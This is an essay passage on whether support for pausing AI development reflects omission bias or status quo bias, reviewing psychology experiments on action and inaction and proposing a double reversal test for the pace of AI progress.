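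*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that faster progress may lower the chance that humanity ever suffers a catastrophe it cannot survive. Suppose each stage of technology carries a danger of 0.1% a year. Ten years at a stage then carries a total risk of about 1%, and five years about half that. A richer society will also give up more for safety, so acceleration may bring the safer period forward. This argument works when the danger comes from time spent at a stage and all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together, but it doesn't work if the danger comes from moving too quickly to the next stage, which is what most people who want to slow AI down are worried about.

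Toby Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings the end of humanity closer. If all progress came one year earlier, people would in effect skip a year at today's level. If humanity still ended on the same date, they would gain an extra year at the highest level they ever reach, which could be worth far more. But if the end also came a year earlier, they would lose the skipped year and gain nothing. Ord thinks we know too little about which is true to assume that advancing progress is good, and suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress come first.

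These models differ most in whose interests they count and where they place the danger. The legislator's five-year delay shows how much the first difference matters. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, five years is the best delay for people now alive when the present risk is about 32%. If the goal is humanity's survival, and other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, five years is best when the present risk is about 1.6%. Her opponent can dispute either figure, but he would do better to question the 10%. If researchers could remove only 1% of the risk each year while they waited for a stronger system to study, no delay would benefit people now alive unless the present risk was above 69%.

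## Could omission bias explain the intuition instead?

A legislator who can't defend her five-year delay with a model like these may have omission bias rather than status quo bias. Omission bias makes harm from acting seem worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. People sometimes oppose a step because they would feel less responsible for the outcome if nobody took it. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote the suggestion that omission bias explains some of the findings attributed to status quo bias. The two are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing. But AI progress continues when governments do nothing, so the two biases can favor opposite policies on AI.

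### The vaccination experiments

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012, first published in 1990), Ritov and Baron asked participants to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants named a figure well below 9. The reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average, so they would turn down a vaccine that cut the risk of death from 10 to 6. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

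Participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they read that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. They were more reluctant when some children belonged to a group at particular risk of death, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could show who was in it. A parent in that version doesn't know whether their child is in the group and couldn't find out by waiting. Reluctance to act can therefore look like a concern for option value even when there is nothing to learn.

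Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, put similar questions to 41 people. With the flu again killing 10 in 10,000, 20% said they probably would not vaccinate even if only 1 in 10,000 vaccinated children died. The share rose to 34% at 5 deaths and 51% at 9. However, 12% would probably still have vaccinated at 13 deaths, more than the flu would cause. People were more willing to vaccinate if the deaths occurred because the vaccine had failed to stop the flu than if the vaccine had caused the same number of deaths.

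Real parents show a similar pattern. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Respondents who showed more omission bias tended to be more resistant to the vaccine. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and links this to the blame they expected to bear for side effects. These are correlations, though, and a parent who already distrusted vaccines might give reluctant answers to the questions measuring omission bias as well as those about vaccination.

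### Harm by silence

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, looked for the same bias in moral judgements. Their 57 students read about John, a club tennis player due to play a star in a final. The star is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the restaurant's house salad dressing, and John hopes he will eat it and be ill. In some endings John recommends the dressing. In another the star orders it himself and John says nothing. Most students (65%) rated the silence as less bad than the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident lets the police fine the wrong driver, either by lying or by keeping quiet. In this case, 68% rated keeping quiet as less bad than lying, and nobody rated it as worse.

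Someone who keeps quiet may have been less determined to do harm, which would be a good reason to judge him less severely. To remove that reason, the researchers gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when the star orders it. Thirty-three agreed that John's intention was the same either way, but ten of those (30%) still thought the recommendation was more immoral, compared with 65% in the earlier experiment. Doubts about John's intentions may therefore explain part of the first result, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including how people gave their answers.

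In another story, a railway mechanic sees a runaway train heading for a group of workmen and can switch it to a track with another group. Of 32 people with usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to let it run towards three, and none thought the reverse. Ten preferred switching it towards the smaller group, of two men, to letting it run towards two, and nine preferred the opposite. If people simply reacted more strongly to actions, they should also have given the mechanic extra credit for that switch. One participant explained, "If I do nothing, it's not exactly me who did it."

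In the last of these experiments that bears on AI, 48 people rated treating and not treating an infection from the position of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. The infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment prevented this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In half the cases, these figures were reversed. Overall, participants rated not treating 16 points higher than treating on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 11 points for the doctor, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, though chance could account for the differences between the roles. Most people still preferred whichever option was safer. In 13% of comparisons, participants favoured not treating even though it was more dangerous, and in 2% they favoured treating even though it was more dangerous.

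### Not acting and not changing

In the experiments on inherited investments, a student could keep the existing portfolio by doing nothing. Her choice to keep it could therefore come from an attachment to the portfolio or from a reluctance to act. Four examples show how to separate the two:

| | Things stay the same | Things change |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Keep the investments you inherited | Let the poison disappear, so that intelligence rises |
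| Act | Put the poison back, so that intelligence stays where it is | Raise intelligence by gene therapy |

Omission bias favours doing nothing, and status quo bias favours keeping things as they are. Most everyday decisions are between doing nothing, which keeps things as they are, and acting to change them, so both biases recommend the same option. An experimenter who wants to know which bias is at work has to offer a different kind of choice, such as one where keeping things as they are requires action.

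Baron and Ritov separated the two biases in 1992. When participants had to act to keep the status quo, they preferred to do nothing and lose it. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options would bring about something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. Baron and Ritov concluded that what people had called status quo bias was largely omission bias.

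In his 1994 experiments, Schweitzer, like Baron and Ritov, found omission bias when neither option preserved the status quo. But he also found status quo bias when both options required action, which they had not.

Baron and Ritov's 1994 study provides evidence for both positions. They asked 89 people to imagine having high cholesterol and choosing between two medicines. In some questions, the pharmacy would keep supplying the current medicine unless the patient asked for another. When the result was the same, 44% of participants tended to rate doing nothing above switching, and 22% did the reverse. In other questions, the patient had to choose one of the medicines, so staying with the current one also required a decision. The preference for staying then almost vanished, with 30% tending to rate staying higher and 25% tending to rate switching higher.

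In another of their experiments, 63 people played a government official whose trade policy would affect unemployment in an industry, or an employee choosing a pension fund. They rated the same unemployment or interest rate about 7 or 8 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100, when it matched the present rate. This preference did not depend on whether keeping the rate steady required action. It seems to be real but small, and it is the closest that any of these experiments comes to the attachment to a parameter's present value that the reversal test is meant to detect.

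### How far to trust the experiments

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) argues that the vaccination studies showed neither a general reluctance to vaccinate nor that such a reluctance would be a mistake. Connolly and Reb questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced. They also found problems with the earlier measures that could make a majority look opposed to vaccination when it wasn't. For example, it is harder for people to state the highest risk they would tolerate than to say whether they would vaccinate.

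Connolly and Reb think the regret people expect to feel explains their choices better than a preference for inaction does. Some participants vaccinated to avoid regret, and others refused for the same reason. In follow-up studies, few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people often don't know what influenced them. The participants in St Andrews who kept their lottery cards, for instance, talked about the top prize.

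The disagreement is partly about how many people have to show the bias before it matters. By Baron and Ritov's own figures, probably only about a third of people would have refused a vaccine half as dangerous as the flu. Their reply, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reports that the bias appeared again with better methods, but that some people have the opposite bias and prefer to act. They argue that a substantial minority is enough to cause concern. This is reasonable for public decisions, where a minority can decide a close vote. They also conclude that the bias is mostly a dislike of causing harm directly, rather than of acting itself.

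Context can also reverse omission bias. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) asked people about a manager deciding whether to change a production process. People judged changing the process more favorably than leaving it alone when the manager did not know how the change would turn out, or knew that it was an improvement. They judged the change less favorably only when the manager learned that the rejected option would have done even better.

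The moral judgements have held up well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave the stories about the tennis player and the witness to 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending per story, whereas participants in the original study compared the endings side by side. People who read about a harmful act still judged it more immoral than others judged the harmful silence, by a little under half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the silence about five times in eight. Participants also saw the act as more intentional, so John's motives may again be affecting the judgements, which the side-by-side comparison was meant to prevent. They attributed more regret to the person who had kept quiet, although the researchers had expected the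 opposite from earlier research.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average omission bias was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their checks suggested that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. A politician who bases her decisions on what voters would blame her for may show the larger effect in those decisions.

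### When the preference is no mistake

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. On this view, doing harm is worse than allowing it, so someone who allows a greater harm to avoid doing a smaller one has made no error. Whether omission bias is really a bias therefore depends partly on moral philosophy.

Spranca and colleagues accept that the distinction is often useful. People who fail to prevent harm may not have known about it, and those who cause it usually had stronger intentions and made more effort. Many European countries punish people for failing to help a stranger in danger, but few US states do. When knowledge, intentions and outcomes are the same, however, Spranca and colleagues side with philosophers who think the distinction has no moral importance of its own. One of them, Jonathan Bennett, points out that John has few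 ways of getting his opponent to eat the dressing and many ways of not preventing it, but doubts that the number of ways could matter morally. Peter Singer and R. M. Hare reject the distinction because they judge decisions by their intended consequences.

Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock, defend it. Spranca and colleagues reply that the defence relies on intuitions about particular cases, and that these can mislead philosophers as well as students. The cases may also differ in other ways. Someone who refuses to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten may be right because giving in would encourage more such threats.

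This reply is not decisive, since the belief that only consequences matter also depends on intuitions. The vaccination results even fit a moral principle quite well. A vaccine that kills children who would have survived the flu makes those children worse off, but one that kills only children who would have died anyway makes nobody worse off. People who care about that difference would become more willing to vaccinate in the second case, as the participants did. The principle is harder to apply to a parent deciding for one child, because refusing the safer vaccine lowers that child's chance of surviving.

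*Consequences, norms, and inaction* argues that a bias toward harmful inaction is part of why people follow moral rules even when breaking them would lead to better results. It also warns that participants often do not accept a researcher's assumptions about which outcome is worse or which choice breaks a rule, so someone who seems to prefer the greater harm may not believe that it is greater.

An engineer who says "it would be wrong for me to build this, even if the world would be no safer without me" is not judging consequences, so the reversal test does not apply to her objection and she needs no argument about option value. If she also claims that waiting would have better results, she has to support that claim separately.

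The distinction also excuses some people more than others. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't plead that he only allowed it. Similarly, several of the students who saw no difference between lying and silence explained that the witness had a duty to report the truth. Governments have a duty to protect the public, so they have less right than a bystander to say that they merely let something happen.

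### Developers and governments

None of these experiments asked about AI. What follows is an inference from them, and nobody has tested it in any study described here.

| Who decides | What refraining means | What omission bias favours | What status quo bias about the level favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Not building the next system | Restraint | A freeze |
| A government | Letting developers continue | The current course, and no pause | A freeze |

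If a developer had both status quo bias and omission bias, the two would favor the same choice, so a critic could not easily tell which was responsible. In a government, they conflict. The legislator wants a law that stops companies from doing something they would otherwise do, and passing it would be an act. If the law delays a cure, she will have contributed to patients' deaths. Omission bias should therefore make her less willing to propose it. It would instead support the view of her opponent, who wants to leave the companies alone.

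A legislator could still have omission bias if she forgets which role she is in. People who discuss AI often say "we", meaning humanity. For humanity, building a powerful system is the act and not building it is the omission. A legislator who thinks "we shouldn't do this" may be reacting as if she were the one building it, when her choice is whether to pass a law.

A government that builds AI itself is in the developer's position. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, extinction is somewhat more likely if the rival builds superintelligence first than if your country does. If agreement with the rival is impossible, refusing to build means choosing the larger danger, much as the reluctant parents did. A person might still refuse on principle, because she does not want her own country to be the one that kills everybody, but then she should give that as her reason rather than claim that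 refusing is safer.

Baron and Jurney's *Norms against voting for coerced reform* provides separate evidence that people resist compulsory reforms. Participants sometimes would not support a binding law even though they admitted it would improve matters. They objected that it would harm some group, take away a choice people ought to have, or distribute the burdens unfairly. All three objections apply to a pause in AI development. A voter could therefore agree that a pause would do more good than harm and still vote against it, perhaps out of respect for people's rights.

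The evidence about officials is less clear than the table suggests. In Baron and Ritov's unemployment questions, people showed no reliable overall preference for leaving the policy alone. When the outcome was the worse of the two possibilities, 53% tended to judge the official who did nothing more favourably, and 25% the one who acted. When it was the better of the two, 55% tended to favour the official who acted, and 30% the one who did nothing. In a later version that asked people to compare two decisions directly, they favoured inaction overall by 43% to 20%.

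If voters judge AI policy the same way, an official who imposes a pause risks extra blame but can also earn extra credit. The credit may be hard to get, because people can see the companies that lost business but not a disaster that the pause prevented.

Both predictions also depend on what happens by default. A company that has hired staff, signed contracts and started training a model has to act to stop, so carrying on may feel like the omission to its managers. The production experiment suggests that people may even expect managers to make changes, in which case omission bias would do little to restrain a developer. But if the law forbids anyone to train a powerful system without a licence, a government official who does nothing stops development. An official who leaned towards the current course before such a law took effect might lean towards restraint afterwards, without having changed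 her mind about AI.

Distance from the harm may also weaken omission bias. An official who allows a company to build a dangerous system might hurt people, but only indirectly. The same is true of an official whose pause delays a cure, since the patients die of their disease. If omission bias is mainly a dislike of causing harm directly, both officials should feel it less strongly than a parent who holds a child's arm for an injection.

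Researchers could test whether omission bias explains the intuition by giving all participants the same forecast of AI's benefits and dangers. Some participants would play developers and others officials. Some would read that AI will advance unless they act, and others that it will stand still unless they act. If participants recommended whatever would happen by default, omission bias would be the better explanation. If they preferred the present level of AI in both versions, status quo bias would be the better explanation.

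### A double reversal test for the pace of AI

The double reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord illustrated with the poisoned water, can also help separate these attitudes. It needs an outside event that changes the pace of AI progress and later goes away. Suppose again that an index of AI capability stands at 100 and is rising by 10 points a year.

A chip shortage cuts the index's rise to 6 points a year. Governments can make up the difference by building chip factories, which will keep running until somebody closes them. Should they build the factories? Several years later the shortage ends, and with the extra factories still running, the index would rise by 14 points a year. Should governments now close them?

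In the mirror case, a scientific breakthrough increases the index's annual rise from 10 points to 14. Governments can bring it back to 10 by limiting the computing power companies may use to train a model, and the limit stays in force until somebody repeals it. Later the benefits of the breakthrough run out, and the index would rise by only 6 points a year with the limit in place. Should governments lift the limit?

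| Stage | Points a year in the shortage case | Points a year in the breakthrough case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 10 | 10 |
| The event happens | 6 | 14 |
| Governments offset it | 10 | 10 |
| The event ends and the offset remains | 14 | 6 |

Anyone who would build the factories and then keep them has accepted a faster pace than today's. By the double reversal test, this person has some reason to build them now, even without a shortage. Similarly, someone who would impose the limit and then keep it has some reason to impose it now, even without a breakthrough.

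People with different attitudes give different answers. Those who would have refused the first intervention can answer the second and fourth questions by imagining that an earlier government made it anyway.

| Attitude | Build the factories? | Close them afterwards? | Impose the limit? | Lift it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias about the rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omission bias in a government | No | No | No | No |
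| The view that slower progress keeps more options open | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wish for faster progress | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Someone attached to today's rate would always act to restore it. An official with omission bias would never act, so she would accept whatever rate resulted. Someone who values options, and thinks slower progress preserves more of them, would welcome the shortage as a slowdown nobody had to impose, and would keep the limit for as long as she could still learn something useful. If the shortage stopped safety researchers from getting chips, she might want the government to supply chips only to them.

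Giving the same answer to all four questions does not prove a bias. A person who says yes every time may think that the present rate is the fastest that schools, courts and safety researchers can cope with, and that a slower one would lose benefits and gain nothing. The ordinary reversal test requires an explanation from her, and this might be a good one if she has evidence for it. A person who says no every time may believe that governments usually make things worse when they interfere with technology. This is the reply from backfiring, and she would then need to say how likely each intervention is to fail.

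The questions also can't detect status quo bias about the *level* of AI. Someone attached to today's systems would want them to improve as slowly as possible, so she would refuse the factories and keep the limit, giving the same four answers as the person who values options. To tell them apart, a critic could ask each of them what discovery would make them lift the limit, since the person who values options should be able to name one.

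### Why the result is weaker than in the poisoned water

Much of the argument for enhancement depends on how absurd it seems to put poison into the water supply. Closing some factories or letting a subsidy expire doesn't seem absurd, and governments regularly end emergency measures when the emergency is over. A person can build the factories during the shortage and close them afterwards, just as people in Bostrom and Ord's other example could stop taking growth hormone once the threat to their height had passed. In either case, the test would provide no evidence of status quo bias.

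Part of the absurdity may come from omission bias, because restoring the poison means injuring people by an act. To test how much, suppose that the treatment is a free daily pill instead of a permanent gene therapy. Once the poison is gone, people could return to their former intelligence by stopping the pill. Nobody would have to be poisoned, yet stopping would still seem foolish. The argument for enhancement still works in this version because most people think more intelligence would be good for them. There is no such agreement about AI, where people dispute whether a faster pace would be good at all.

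Who has to act in the AI version also depends on small details. If the government pays an annual subsidy instead of building factories, it has to vote for the money every year. An official with omission bias would let the subsidy lapse, even though she would have left the factories open. The limit on computing power could likewise expire on a fixed date or last until repeal. Anyone who uses the test should try both versions. If a person's answer changes with the wording of the law while the cost and the pace of progress stay the same, omission bias is a likely reason.

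A harder problem is that AI does not stand still between the stages. In the story of the poison, 110 means the same thing at the end as it would have meant at the beginning. But a rise of 14 points a year from an index of 130 is not the same as a rise of 14 from 100. Suppose that the shortage lasts three years and that systems at 150 can do AI research without human help. The dates are then quite different:

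| What governments do | When the index reaches 150 |
|---|---|
| Speed up to 14 points a year now, with no shortage | In about 3.6 years |
| Offset the shortage, then keep the factories | In about 4.4 years |
| Offset the shortage, then close the factories | In 5 years |

Someone who approves of the second course has not approved of the first, which leaves about ten months less to prepare. She may also know more by the second decision. If researchers learn during the shortage how to detect an AI system that hides its intentions, she can reasonably keep the factories open, but that would not have justified speeding up three years earlier, when nobody could detect one. If researchers discover a new danger, she can reasonably close the factories even though she was right to build them. The double reversal test assumes that the facts stay the same, but her two answers might differ because the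 facts have changed.

A shorter shortage would reduce this problem, because in a single month the index rises by less than one point and people learn little. But hardly anyone would build factories to make up for one month, so the first answer would probably be no because of the expense. Bostrom and Ord could specify a cheap, permanent therapy without making their story incoherent, but it is hard to think of a cheap, permanent offset for AI that works at once and has no other effects.

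The questions are still worth asking both sides of the legislature, as long as nobody treats the answers as proof. The legislator's opponent says he wants development to continue at its usual speed. If he would build the factories in a shortage but would call a limit after a breakthrough intolerable interference, then neither a preference for the usual speed nor a dislike of intervention explains his position. He wants AI to go faster, and should argue for that. The legislator, if she means what she says about options, should refuse the factories and support the limit. If she would reject both because she thinks governments should leave technology alone, she will struggle to explain why she proposed a five-year delay.
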